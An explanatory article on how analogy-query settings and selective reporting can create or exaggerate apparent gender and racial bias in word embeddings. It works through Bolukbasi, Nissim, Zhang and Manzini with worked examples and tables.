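# How selective reporting can create apparent bias in word embeddings, and how to guard against it

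## What word embeddings are and why selected examples mislead

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a vector, a list of numbers. A program builds the table from a large body of text by tracking which words occur near each other, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Programmers use these vectors as a rough stand-in for word meaning when they build software that ranks documents or classifies the tone of a review. The vectors also reflect how people write about men and women, and researchers search them for associations that look like social prejudice.

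In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a public embedding learned from Google News text, which represents each of 3 million words and phrases as 300 numbers. The query "man is to computer programmer as woman is to X" returned "homemaker", a result that is now well known. To judge from this one analogy whether the embedding as a whole ties women to housework and men to technical jobs, a reader needs to know what the arithmetic behind the query measures and how the analogy was chosen from all the possible ones.

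### Vectors, similarity and the gender direction

Suppose each word had two numbers instead of 300, and the whole vocabulary were man (1, 3), woman (3, 1), king (3, 5), queen (5, 3), engineer (2, 4), nurse (4, 2) and teacher (3, 3). Each word could then be drawn on a graph as an arrow from the origin to its point.

The usual measure of how related two words are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their arrows. To compute it, multiply the matching numbers, add the products, and divide by the two lengths multiplied together:

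cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. For nurse and woman, the sum is 4×3 + 2×1 = 14 and the lengths multiply to about 14.14, so dividing gives 0.99. For nurse and man, the result is 0.71.

A word's nearest neighbours are the words with the highest cosine similarity to it. In this toy example, the nearest neighbour of "nurse" is "queen", at 0.997, slightly ahead of "woman". That result is silly, and it happens because the vocabulary has only seven words and every word has a nearest neighbour, even if no other word is close to it.

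Analogies work by adding and subtracting vectors. King − man + woman is (3, 5) − (1, 3) + (3, 1) = (5, 3), which is queen. Likewise, engineer − man + woman is (4, 2), which is nurse. In a real embedding the sum almost never lands exactly on a word, so the program returns the word with the highest cosine to it. If we delete nurse from the toy vocabulary, the query returns queen, and nobody would report "man is to engineer as woman is to queen" as a finding.

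Subtracting man from woman gives (2, −2), and scaling the result to length 1 gives a gender direction, (0.71, −0.71). The cosine between a word's vector and this direction measures how far the word leans towards woman or man.

| Word | Cosine with man | Cosine with woman | Cosine with gender direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.99 | 0.71 | −0.32 |
| teacher | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| nurse | 0.71 | 0.99 | +0.32 |

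A word's embedding suggests gender bias when it lies closer to "woman" than to "man", or the reverse. Closeness to one of them is not enough because, as Bolukbasi and colleagues point out, "nurse" may lie close to "woman" simply because both words refer to people, and it lies fairly close to "man" too. They also found that a single pair of words is an unreliable measure, since "man" is an exclamation and a verb as well as a noun. They therefore took ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John", and computed the difference within each. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the one direction that best accounts for all ten differences. That direction explained most of the variation among them, which would not happen with ten random vectors.

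### Why the selection rule matters

Readers see the homemaker analogy because someone ran queries, looked at the results, and chose what to report. The strength of such a report as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the report would appear if the embedding is biased, divided by the chance that it would appear if the embedding is not. A ratio of 8 multiplies the odds of bias by eight, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Both chances depend on the rule for choosing what to report.

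Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this with a coin in the essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. The coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and the two cases start out equally likely. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. What this report implies about the coin depends on how the reporter chose which flips to mention. Zack M. Davis calculated the probabilities in a 2019 follow-up, *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*. If the reporter chose those three flips in advance, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and the probability rises to 8/9, or 0.89. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, then the other seven flips were tails, and the probability drops to 0.06.

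The answer to the two-child puzzle also depends on how the information was obtained. A man has two children, and one of them is a boy. How likely is it that both are boys? The probability is one in three if he was asked whether he has at least one boy and said yes, and one in two if he named the sex of a child picked at random. *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities*, by Maya Bar-Hillel and Ruma Falk, and the later *Variations on the two-child problem* (2023) both trace the confusion to unstated assumptions about how the information came to light.

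A striking example from an embedding is closer to the best of many draws. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment that models this well. In it, 414 students played a game with two kinds of urn. The letter A appears on 45% of the balls in a red urn and 10% of those in a yellow urn. One player sees the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn from it at random, and earns more the more firmly a second player believes that the urn is red. In the simplest version, the first player may show only one ball.

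If the player drew only one ball, an A has a likelihood ratio of 0.45/0.10, or 4.5. If the player drew ten and showed the best, the relevant chance is of getting at least one A in ten draws, which is 1 − 0.55¹⁰ for the red urn and 1 − 0.90¹⁰ for the yellow one.

| Balls drawn | Chance of an A to show, red urn | Chance of an A to show, yellow urn | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the urn is red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
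| 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.651 | 1.53 | 0.60 |
| 50 | above 0.999 | 0.995 | 1.005 | 0.50 |

When someone can choose which of fifty balls to show, an A is no evidence of the urn's color, even if it really came from that urn, because a yellow urn would have supplied one too.

The students who received the message knew how many balls the other player had to choose from, but they still corrected too little. Their average guess on seeing an A was 0.82 when there was one ball and 0.64 when there were fifty. A guess of 0.50 would have been too sceptical, because some of the players who chose the ball were reluctant to mislead, so an A was still slightly informative. Farina and colleagues allowed for this and found that, for messages of equal quality, moving from one ball to fifty lowered guesses by 17 points on a 100-point scale, while the best response to how those players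 actually behaved was a drop of 26. Readers of a published analogy are in a worse position, because usually nobody tells them the size of the pool it was chosen from. Benjamin Enke's *What you see* also raises the possibility that selection never comes to mind at all, in which case readers would not think to ask.

An embedding offers an enormous pool of word pairs to select from. Bolukbasi and colleagues cut their vocabulary down to 26,377 words, which still leaves nearly 700 million ordered pairs to compare with she and he. These pairs are not independent draws, because words on the same topic are correlated. The effective pool is therefore much smaller than the count, and the urn formula would exaggerate the damage. But a much smaller pool can still do damage, since fifty independent draws were enough to ruin the A.

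### Cherry-picking, p-hacking, HARKing and forking paths

Four practices shrink the likelihood ratio by raising the chance that a striking report would appear even without bias. They differ in what the researcher does and knows.

Cherry-picking is the deliberate form of selective reporting, in which a researcher sees both favourable and unfavourable results but publishes only the favourable ones. In an embedding study, for example, a researcher might run forty analogies, find three that sound sexist, and publish those three without mentioning the other thirty-seven.

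P-hacking means running several analyses on the same data and reporting those that reach statistical significance. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and by convention a value under 0.05 counts as significant. A researcher who runs one planned test therefore gets a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no real effect. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated 15,000 samples with no real effect. Allowing a choice between two outcome measures or their average raised the false alarm rate to 9.5%. Also allowing researchers to collect a few extra observations, control for gender and drop one of three conditions raised it to 61%. They then used the same kinds of flexibility on real data from 20 students and got a significant result (p = 0.040) for the impossible claim that hearing "When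 I'm Sixty-Four" makes people almost a year and a half younger.

Simmons and colleagues attribute this to self-persuasion rather than malice, since the right analysis is often unclear and the researcher wants a result. *Psychology's Renaissance* (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2017), a later review by the same three psychologists, argues that researchers seldom abandon a failed study. They reanalyse it until it works, so the results missing from the literature are mostly failed analyses. This fits embeddings well, because a new query takes a few seconds and a researcher can keep using an embedding after one word list gives an uninteresting answer.

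Norbert Kerr's *HARKing* (1998) named the practice of hypothesizing after the results are known, in which a researcher presents a hypothesis suggested by the results as if it had come first. For example, a researcher might scroll through the words that lean towards "she", notice "softball", and write a paper testing whether embeddings associate women with softball. The test cannot fail, because the same result both prompted the hypothesis and confirms it. How much harm this does is disputed. In *The Costs of HARKing*, Rubin (2019) argues that the twelve costs Kerr listed are misconceived or lack evidence. Even so, a reader who takes the hypothesis for a prediction will give the softball result too much weight.

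Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish four ways to test a hypothesis on data y. First, a researcher can run the only test there is. Second, a researcher can choose one test from many before seeing the data. The result is then T(y; φ), where φ stands for choices such as which cases to drop and which comparison to make. Third, a researcher can run one test when different data would have led to a different one. The choices then depend on the data, and the result is T(y; φ(y)). Fourth, a researcher can fish, which means running many tests and reporting the best. The third way is the hardest to notice, and Gelman and Loken think most researchers follow it. When critics point this out, the researchers hear an accusation of fishing and reply that they ran only one analysis. That reply can be honest, but it doesn't address whether they would have run a different analysis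 on different data.

Their examples include two studies of how women's behaviour changes around ovulation, published by different teams in the same psychology journal in 2013. One team compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and excluded the rest. Each team could defend its choice, and each found a statistically significant result with it. If the first team's data had looked wrong in the first days of the cycle, it could have switched to the second team's window and truthfully claimed to be following the literature.

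In *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014), the published version of the paper, Gelman and Loken state that a p-value counts as evidence only if the researcher would have done the same analysis on other data. They accept that it looks odd to criticise people for analyses they never ran, but answer that anyone who uses a p-value has to consider those analyses, because a p-value is itself a statement about data that did not occur. They sympathise with researchers who reply that a paper should report whatever turned up, but researchers who take that position have to give up the p-value.

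Forking paths arise just as easily in embedding studies. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how occupations lean along she − he, explaining that these words are frequent and have fewer alternative meanings than "woman" and "man". That is a good reason, and nothing suggests they came up with it after seeing the results. But if woman − man had given tidier results, they could have justified that pair too, since occupations are nouns and so are "woman" and "man". A time-stamped plan would rule out changing the pair after seeing the results. Without one, forking is normal in research and is not a sign of misconduct. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, a paper on running all the defensible versions of an analysis, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman include their own work in that description.

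### Whether bias exists and whether an example shows it

An embedding can be thoroughly biased even when the analogy chosen to illustrate the bias is only a product of how the query was set up. Gelman and Loken make the same distinction in psychology. They argue that the published claims are less well supported than presented, not that they are false.

The analogy in the homemaker paper's title is weak evidence, because the rules of an analogy query limit which words can come back. In the same paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues had a program generate 150 she–he analogies and asked ten crowd workers to judge each one. For 29 of the analogies, at least five workers saw a gender stereotype. The team also compared where occupations fall along the she − he direction with how stereotyped crowd workers thought those occupations were, and found a correlation of 0.51. The researchers' choice of settings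 affects both results, but both include cases that don't fit the pattern as well as cases that do, so they are much better evidence about the embedding than any single analogy could be.

Yudkowsky warns in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* against using selection as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome argument. The A from the urn was weak evidence when it was the best of fifty, but it was never evidence for yellow. Davis argues in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* that selection does the least harm when the researcher declares it, because a reader who knows the rule can correct for it. A reader can use "the six most stereotyped of 150 analogies" as evidence, but if the same six are only called "examples", the reader has to guess how many analogies they were chosen from.

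## Setting up the analogy query: permitted answers, thresholds and vocabulary

Even a researcher who publishes the result of every query has filtered the evidence, because analogy code rules out some answers before the search begins. For "man is to doctor as woman is to X", standard code cannot return "doctor", the answer that many people would call unbiased. The formula, distance limit and vocabulary cutoff then determine whether the program returns "nurse", "midwife" or "gynecologist".

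### Three formulas

Write the query as "A is to B as C is to X", and let a, b, c and x be the vectors of the four words, each scaled to length 1. In the homemaker query, A is "man", B is "computer programmer" and C is "woman". The usual method of adding and subtracting vectors goes by the name 3CosAdd. It looks for the word X with the highest value of

cos(x, b − a + c)

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that this always picks the same word as

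cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, c)

So the winning word is close to "computer programmer", close to "woman" and far from "man". But the three terms can differ in size, and one large term can decide the result. Levy and Goldberg give the example "London is to England as Baghdad is to X". The answer should be Iraq, but 3CosAdd returned Mosul, an Iraqi city, because Mosul's cosine with Baghdad is 0.755 and Iraq's is 0.631.

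They proposed multiplying instead, in a formula called 3CosMul:

cos(x, b) × cos(x, c) / (cos(x, a) + ε)

Here ε is 0.001 and prevents division by zero. Iraq now scores 0.736 and Mosul 0.691. On a standard set of about 19,500 questions with known answers, such as "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to Japan", the change raised accuracy from 62.7% to 66.7%.

According to a footnote in the same paper, cosines in an embedding can be negative, so the user should first rescale them to run from 0 to 1, using (cos + 1)/2. Rescaling can change the answer. In the Baghdad example, it gives Mosul 0.87 and Iraq 0.83, so the wrong answer, Mosul, again scores highest. Gensim, a popular Python library, uses the rescaled version with an ε of 0.000001. Results reported as 3CosMul in two papers may therefore come from different formulas.

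Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote a third formula for a different task. The researcher supplies only A and C, such as "he" and "she", and the program searches for pairs of words, B and X, whose difference points in the same direction:

S(b, x) = cos(a − c, b − x) if |b − x| ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold δ keeps B and X from being too far apart. This formula produced the 150 she–he analogies that crowd workers rated. Researchers don't have to supply an input word such as "doctor" or "computer programmer", so they have less opportunity to run only the queries that look promising. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, credit the formula with this advantage, although they fix B when they compare it with the other two formulas.

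Nissim and colleagues point out that the homemaker analogy came from 3CosAdd, not from this formula. It could not have been among the 150 rated analogies, because Bolukbasi and colleagues generated their pairs from the 50,000 most frequent entries in the embedding, and "computer programmer" ranks 57,255th. The crowd ratings, which are the better evidence in Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper, therefore apply to a different procedure from the one that produced the analogy in its title. Researchers still use the generated pairs. *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (2025) takes its test words from them and treats "she is to sewing as he is to carpentry" as a stereotype that the embedding learned from its training text.

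### The ban on input words

Word2vec, the program that built the Google News embedding, discards the input words before it reports an answer, as do Gensim and the code by Bolukbasi and colleagues. Gensim, for example, ranks a few more words than the user asked for, then drops any that were in the query. These programs therefore cannot return "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", whatever the embedding contains.

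Nissim and colleagues changed all three programs so that input words could come back, and reran three well-known queries on the Google News embedding.

| Query | 3CosAdd, ban on | 3CosAdd, ban off | 3CosMul, ban on | 3CosMul, ban off | Bolukbasi formula, original limits | Bolukbasi formula, limits lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : X | gynecologist | doctor | gynecologist | doctor | midwife | gynecologist |
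| he : doctor, she : X | nurse | doctor | nurse | doctor | nurse | nurse |
| man : computer programmer, woman : X | homemaker | computer programmer | homemaker | computer programmer | (none) | schoolteacher |

With 3CosAdd and 3CosMul, B replaces every striking answer. The last two columns use Bolukbasi and colleagues' formula, which practically never returns B, because the difference between a word and itself has no direction and the code scores it as zero. The answers in those columns change because Nissim and colleagues lifted the vocabulary cutoff at the same time. One cell is empty because "computer programmer" falls outside the cutoff, so the query could not run.

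The result of the famous doctor–nurse analogy also depends on which words represent gender. The query returns "nurse" with "he" and "she", but "gynecologist" or "midwife" with "man" and "woman".

Nissim and colleagues argue that it is unfair to call an embedding biased for failing to return a word that the code forbids. The code excludes "doctor" whether or not the embedding is biased, so the word's absence is not evidence either way. They add that anyone who thinks "doctor" is the right answer should not run the query with the ban on.

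Even when the query's own words are banned as answers, the choice among the remaining words can still carry information. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender component from words that are neutral by definition, then asked "he is to doctor as she is to X" again. The answer changed from "nurse" to "physician". This suggests that a neutral answer under the ban is a near-synonym of "doctor", and that the gender component had put "nurse" ahead of it. That is some evidence of bias, though it comes from one query that the researchers chose to print.

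The ban on returning a word from the question follows formal definitions of analogy, which usually require four different terms. The method also performs badly without the ban. When Nissim and colleagues lifted it on the standard questions, accuracy averaged over the question categories fell from 0.71 to 0.21 for 3CosAdd and from 0.73 to 0.45 for 3CosMul, mostly because the program returned a word from the question.

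Two earlier papers had found the same thing in other embeddings. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, used questions like "debug is to debugging as scream is to X". Without the ban, the program answered with the third word (here, "scream") 93% of the time and the second ("debugging") another 5%. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, tested GloVe, another family of public embeddings. Lifting the ban cut accuracy from 72% to 19% with 300 numbers per word, and from 46% to 30% with 50.

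A person solving an analogy would also rule out the words in the question, as Linzen acknowledges. But when a solver has that rule built in, its correct answers are weaker evidence about how the embedding itself arranges words.

### Why the answer is usually close to B

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, express the common cause of all these results as a limit. As c approaches a, c − a approaches zero, so b − a + c approaches b. "Man" and "woman" are very close in the Google News embedding, where each is the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine similarity is 0.77, compared with an average of 0.13 for randomly chosen pairs. Adding "woman" and subtracting "man" therefore moves the vector only a short way.

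It is possible to work out how strong a gender association would have to be for another word to beat B once the ban is off. 3CosAdd ranks words by x · (b − a + c). B's own value is 1 + b · (c − a), because the product of a unit vector with itself is 1. The value for any other word is cos(x, b) + x · (c − a). Subtracting one from the other shows that X beats B only if

(x − b) · (c − a) > 1 − cos(x, b)

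The left side is how much further X leans towards "woman" than B does, and the right side is the penalty for not being B. Zhang and colleagues report a cosine of 0.50 between "computer programmer" and "homemaker", so the penalty is 0.50. That cosine also makes the length of x − b equal to 1. The length of c − a is √(2 − 2 × 0.77), or 0.68. For "homemaker" to win, the difference between "homemaker" and "computer programmer" must therefore have a cosine of at least 0.50/0.68, about 0.74, with the difference between "woman" and "man".

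Zhang and colleagues compared the ten gender pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, and found that the average cosine between one pair's difference vector and another's was only 0.5. An unrestricted query would therefore return "homemaker" only if the difference between "homemaker" and "programmer" matched the difference between "woman" and "man" more closely than openly gendered pairs typically match each other.

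Getting "doctor" back when the ban on returning input words is off doesn't show that an embedding is free of bias, because a strongly biased embedding would return it too. The unrestricted query also gives "man is to king as woman is to king", and nobody concludes from this that the embedding has failed to link queens with women. An unrestricted query can return a new word when the two words it compares are further apart. In an earlier version of their paper, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) asked "man is to doctor as dog is to X" with the ban off and got "veterinarian". "Dog" is further from "man" than "woman" is, so the query vector moved further from "doctor".

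When the ban applies, the same short step means the answer is usually one of B's neighbours. Zhang and colleagues conclude that "homemaker" came back because its vector is similar to that of "computer programmer", not because of gender bias. They suspect the similarity itself is noise, as both terms are uncommon and have no obvious connection.

Zhang and colleagues used "man" and "woman" in analogy queries where gender is irrelevant. For example, "man is to apple as woman is to X" returns "apples". They then took 550 word pairs from the standard test questions, leaving out the family category because its pairs do differ in gender. For each pair, they asked "man is to [first word] as woman is to X" and checked whether the query returned the second word. It did for 22% of the pairs overall and 76% of the singular–plural pairs. A man–woman query can therefore turn singulars into plurals, so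 a plausible-looking answer does not prove that gender connects the two words. Zhang and colleagues also note that the other 78% may include many answers that were near neighbours of the first word but not the expected answer.

Linzen had reached a similar result by removing the first pair from the calculation and returning the nearest neighbour of the remaining word. This answered 70% of the plural questions correctly. Even moving in the opposite of the correct direction answered 45% correctly. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, likewise found that 3CosAdd and two better-performing methods all depend on similarity between vectors.

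However, similarity doesn't fully explain 3CosAdd's results. Across all categories, Linzen's nearest-neighbour rule scored about 0.24 and 3CosAdd scored 0.60, so the first pair usually contributes something. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) rejects the 3CosAdd test as a useful measure, but it also cites work showing that embeddings encode some relations as consistent directions, beyond similarity.

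Zhang and colleagues' verdict on "homemaker" is therefore only half established. A cosine of 0.50 explains why the word was a candidate, but not why it was the answer, and they do not report whether it is the nearest neighbour of "computer programmer". If other permitted words are nearer, "homemaker" must have scored higher because it leans further towards "woman". Separate evidence suggests that it does lean that way, since it comes first in Bolukbasi and colleagues' list of the occupations that lean most towards "she", which was measured without an analogy or a ban. Printing the nearest neighbours of "computer programmer" beside the query's answer would largely settle the matter.

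### The distance threshold

Bolukbasi and colleagues' formula avoids the problem of the short step because it compares directions and ignores the distance between A and C. But using direction alone has the opposite weakness. Given "man is to woman as king is to X", such a formula tends to find something female that need not be royal. Levy and Goldberg tested a formula with no limit on distance, and it answered only 14.5% of the standard questions correctly, against 62.7% for 3CosAdd. Bolukbasi and colleagues had the same problem with "he" and "she", where the best partner for the vast majority of words was "her".

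The threshold δ fixes this by admitting only pairs that lie close together. For vectors of length 1,

|b − x|² = 2 − 2 cos(b, x)

so a distance of at most 1 means a cosine of at least 1/2, or an angle of at most 60 degrees. Bolukbasi and colleagues set δ to 1 because it "often works well in practice". They say that a small δ produces pairs of very similar words and a large one produces looser, more "creative" pairs. As Nissim and colleagues observe, there is no set of correct answers against which to tune it.

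Zhang and colleagues also criticize this formula, arguing that it merely returns pairs of similar words. But they write the condition as a distance equal to 1, whereas the original sets an upper limit on the distance. Pairs within that limit are eligible, and the formula ranks them by direction.

An appendix to Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper suggests that their formula and 3CosAdd give very different results. They generated she–he pairs with their own formula and with a rule equivalent to 3CosAdd, took the top 100 from each after removing words that are gendered by definition, and printed the first ten that appeared on only one list. The 3CosAdd rule gave pairs such as "seventh inning" and "eighth inning", "thousands" and "tens", and "unemployment rate" and "jobless rate". Their own formula gave "nurse" and "surgeon", "volleyball" and "football", and "cupcakes" and "pizzas". Similarity explains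 the first group well but the second poorly. The objection is therefore strong against the homemaker analogy and much weaker against the 150 rated ones, although the comparison covers only one value of δ.

### How the threshold and vocabulary change the answer

Nissim and colleagues showed how much these settings matter by running the query "man is to doctor as woman is to X" with Bolukbasi and colleagues' formula under 25 combinations of threshold and vocabulary size. Each column of the table represents a vocabulary of the most frequent entries, and the number in brackets after each threshold is the lowest cosine with "doctor" that threshold allows.

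| Threshold δ | 10,000 entries | 50,000 entries | 100,000 entries | 500,000 entries | All 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (0.68) | doctors | doctors | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 0.9 (0.60) | nurse | nurse | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.0 (0.50) | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.1 (0.40) | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | nurse midwife | nurse midwife |
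| 1.2 (0.28) | woman | woman | gynecologist | nurse midwife | nurse midwife |

"Gynecologist" is the answer in 11 of the 25 cells and "nurse" in only 4. "Nurse midwife" is also the answer in 4, and "midwife", "doctors" and "woman" in 2 each. The original settings, a threshold of 1.0 and a vocabulary of 50,000, give "midwife".

The query returns the highest-scoring word that both settings allow, so each answer disappears when a higher-scoring word becomes available. "Nurse" lies between 0.8 and 0.9 from "doctor", so a threshold of 0.8 excludes it and the plural "doctors" is returned instead. "Midwife" scores higher than "nurse" but is less common and slightly further from "doctor", so it appears only with a larger vocabulary and a threshold of 1.0. "Gynecologist" is within 0.8 of "doctor" and outscores all of these. It would be returned at every threshold in the 50,000 column, but it is the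 51,839th most frequent entry, so the cutoff excludes it.

Leaving out rare words can be reasonable, because their vectors are based on fewer examples. But according to Nissim and colleagues, neither Bolukbasi and colleagues nor a later team that used the same cutoff explained why they chose 50,000. A researcher who chose the equally round 100,000 would have reported "gynecologist", which few readers would have found shocking. Gynecologists are doctors whose patients are women, so the query may have picked up the relation between doctor and patient rather than a belief about which jobs women do. The "veterinarian" answer supports this reading, since veterinarians are doctors who treat dogs.

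The counts are not probabilities, because the 25 combinations are not equally sensible and the totals depend on which vocabulary sizes are included. The 2019 version of the paper has two more vocabulary sizes, 25,000 and 250,000 entries, which raise the count for "nurse" to 7 of 35 and for "gynecologist" to 16 of 35. When Nissim and colleagues used "he" and "she" in place of "man" and "woman", the same formula returned "nurse" both with the original limits and without them, so the grid does not show that "nurse" is always an accident of the settings.

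### What to fix and report, and the reversed query

A researcher should choose the formula, its constants, the threshold, the vocabulary and any spelling filters before running the query, and report them with the answer. Bolukbasi and colleagues, for example, dropped every entry with a capital letter, a digit or punctuation, which removed many possible answers beyond those lost to the frequency cutoff.

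Where the cutoff applies also matters. Bolukbasi and colleagues shortened the whole vocabulary, so "computer programmer" could not appear in a query or an answer. Gensim's equivalent setting limits only the answers, so a query containing "computer programmer" would still run.

Scaling the vectors to length 1 is another choice that papers often leave unstated. In Schluter's tests, omitting this step lowered accuracy on the standard analogy questions from 72% to 65% with 300-dimensional vectors, and from 46% to 21% with 50-dimensional ones.

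Reporting the answer both with and without the ban on input words takes little effort. Gensim's functions drop only inputs given as words, so passing in the vectors themselves gives an unrestricted search. That search is likely to return "doctor" whatever the embedding contains, so the comparison is useful mainly for showing readers that the ban was on when the striking answer appeared. The nearest neighbours of B are more informative, because they show what the program would have returned if gender had played no part. The researcher should also write down beforehand which answer would count as unbiased, and redesign the query if that answer is one of the input words.

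The most useful control is to run the query in reverse, keeping B and swapping the two gender words: "woman is to doctor as man is to X". If the answer is the same in both directions, the gender words did not determine it. "Apples" would probably fail this check, because Linzen's program often found the right plural even when it moved in the wrong direction. In the seven-word embedding used earlier, engineer − man + woman gives "nurse". The reverse, engineer − woman + man, is (0, 6), and the closest permitted word is "king", so the answers differ, as they should if gender is affecting the result.

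Another version of the control feeds the answer back in by asking for X in "man is to homemaker as woman is to X". If this returns "computer programmer", the method supports the stereotype and its opposite equally well. Bolukbasi and colleagues write that 3CosAdd often returns a word very similar to B, and that in most such cases it produces both an analogy and its mirror image. Their own pair formula avoids this because exchanging B and X reverses b − x and changes the sign of the score, so only one of the two orders can score above zero. This is an advantage provided that the researcher reports the score as well as the words, since the top-ranked pair may have a cosine only slightly above zero.

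Even when a query passes these checks, its two directions can give different results for reasons unrelated to the association under study. Linzen reversed the standard questions while keeping the relation the same, so that "debug is to debugging as scream is to X" became "debugging is to debug as screaming is to X". Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. For American cities and their states it fell from 69% to 17%, plausibly because each city has one state but each state has many cities. The categories where accuracy fell most also tended to be those where the nearest-neighbour rule lost the most accuracy. So if "woman is to doctor as man is to X" gives a different result from the original query, swapping the gender words affected the answer, but part of the difference may come from which other words happen to lie nearby.

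## Reading a ranked list: how many results to inspect and which to report

An analogy query scores and ranks every permitted word in the vocabulary. The researcher decides how far down the list to read and which word to report. Readers who see only one word will usually assume it ranked first, but in one widely noticed paper the reported words often ranked lower.

### Three versions of one paper

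In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, Manzini, Yao Chong and colleagues (2019) presented a method for reducing racial and religious bias in embeddings. They illustrated the problem with analogies from embeddings they had trained on Reddit posts. According to Nissim and colleagues, the paper's three versions differ only in the queries and the reported answers.

The analogy in the title came from a query that the team accidentally ran backwards. They meant to ask "black is to criminal as caucasian is to X", but they asked "caucasian is to criminal as black is to X", looked through the top answers, and found "police". The embedding had paired Caucasian with criminal and Black with police, and the paper reported the opposite pairing as evidence of prejudice against Black people. Nissim and colleagues confirmed the mistake with the team.

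The mistake was an unplanned test of the procedure. If the stereotype produced the answer, "police" should appear for the intended query but not for its reverse. It appeared for the reverse, probably because "police" is a near neighbour of "criminal". Someone reading down the list for a word like "police" could therefore expect to find one whether or not the bias exists, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. One accident is not enough to estimate the ratio more precisely.

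Manzini and colleagues corrected the direction in the second version, kept the title, and printed six analogies. The third version has six different ones. Nissim and colleagues looked up all twelve reported answers in the Manzini team's five embeddings, which differ only in the random numbers used to start training. They used 3CosAdd and allowed input words as answers.

| Version | Query | Reported answer | Average rank | Top five answers, averaged |
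|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | caucasian : lawful, black : X | criminal | 2.0 | lawful, criminal, defamation, libel, vigilante |
| Second | asian : yuppie, caucasian : X | hillbilly | 5.0 | yuppie, knighting, pasty, hipster, hillbilly |
| Second | black : killer, asian : X | engineer | 5.2 | addict, aspie, impostor, killer, engineer |
| Second | jew : liberal, christian : X | conservative | 2.0 | liberal, conservative, progressive, heterodox, secular |
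| Second | jew : journalist, muslim : X | terrorist | 1.6 | terrorist, purportedly, journalist, watchdog, cia |
| Second | muslim : regressive, christian : X | conservative | 9.2 | regressive, progressive, milquetoast, liberal, neoliberal |
| Third | black : homeless, caucasian : X | servicemen | 211.6 | homeless, somalis, unemployed, bangladeshi, nigerians |
| Third | caucasian : hillbilly, asian : X | suburban | 60.6 | hillbilly, hippy, hick, redneck, hippie |
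| Third | asian : laborer, black : X | landowner | 3.0 | laborer, landowner, fugitive, worker, millionaire |
| Third | jew : greedy, muslim : X | powerless | 8.8 | greedy, corrupt, rich, marginalized, complacent |
| Third | christian : familial, muslim : X | warzone | 7172 | familial, domestic, marital, bilateral, mutual |
| Third | muslim : uneducated, christian : X | intellectually | 16.6 | uneducated, uninformed, idealistic, elitist, arrogant |

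In five of the six queries from the second version, an input word outranks the reported answer. This is less serious than it sounds, because standard code deletes input words. Once "lawful" is deleted, "criminal" ranks first in its list, and deleting input words also puts "conservative" first in the query about Jews and liberals. "Terrorist" comes first in at least two of five embeddings even without this deletion, since its average rank of 1.6 means that its five ranks add up to 8.

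The other three answers came from further down the top ten. "Engineer" is the clearest case. "Black is to killer as asian is to engineer" reads as a flattering stereotype about Asians, but "addict" and "impostor" both rank above "engineer".

The second version of *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (2019) describes keeping only the results common to all five embeddings, then running each analogy in reverse and accepting it if the source word appeared in the top ten. Requiring agreement across five embeddings protects against the accidents of a single training run. The reversal is a weaker check than it seems, because close neighbours tend to retrieve each other whatever groups the query names. Swapping the group words, as in "black is to lawful as caucasian is to X", would have been more informative.

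Nissim and colleagues tested the analogies in the opposite direction from the one printed in the second version, so their queries match the team's filter. That filter would produce average ranks below ten, like those in the table, but these ranks don't show how far down the list "lawful" was when the query started from "criminal".

The third version is harder to explain. Nissim and colleagues could not tell which formula the team had used, so they tried three. 3CosAdd came closest, but none of the three could reasonably reproduce four of the six analogies, even within the top ten. The vocabulary had at most 50,000 words, so a rank of 7,172 is about a seventh of the way down. It is more likely that some other formula or filter produced "warzone" than that someone read 7,000 answers to find it. The rank is also an average over five embeddings, so a single embedding that ranked the word near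 35,000th could account for it even if the other four ranked the word near the top. The table is therefore good evidence that readers cannot check these four analogies, but it does little to show that anyone picked them from far down a list.

Nissim and colleagues also question the inputs. The query already contains a negative stereotype because it pairs Jews with "greedy", and it is unclear what an unbiased answer for Muslims would be. The researcher supplies three of the four words in an analogy like this, and much of the offence comes from those three.

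The president of the Association for Computational Linguistics showed analogies from the paper's second version in the opening speech of the association's 2019 conference.

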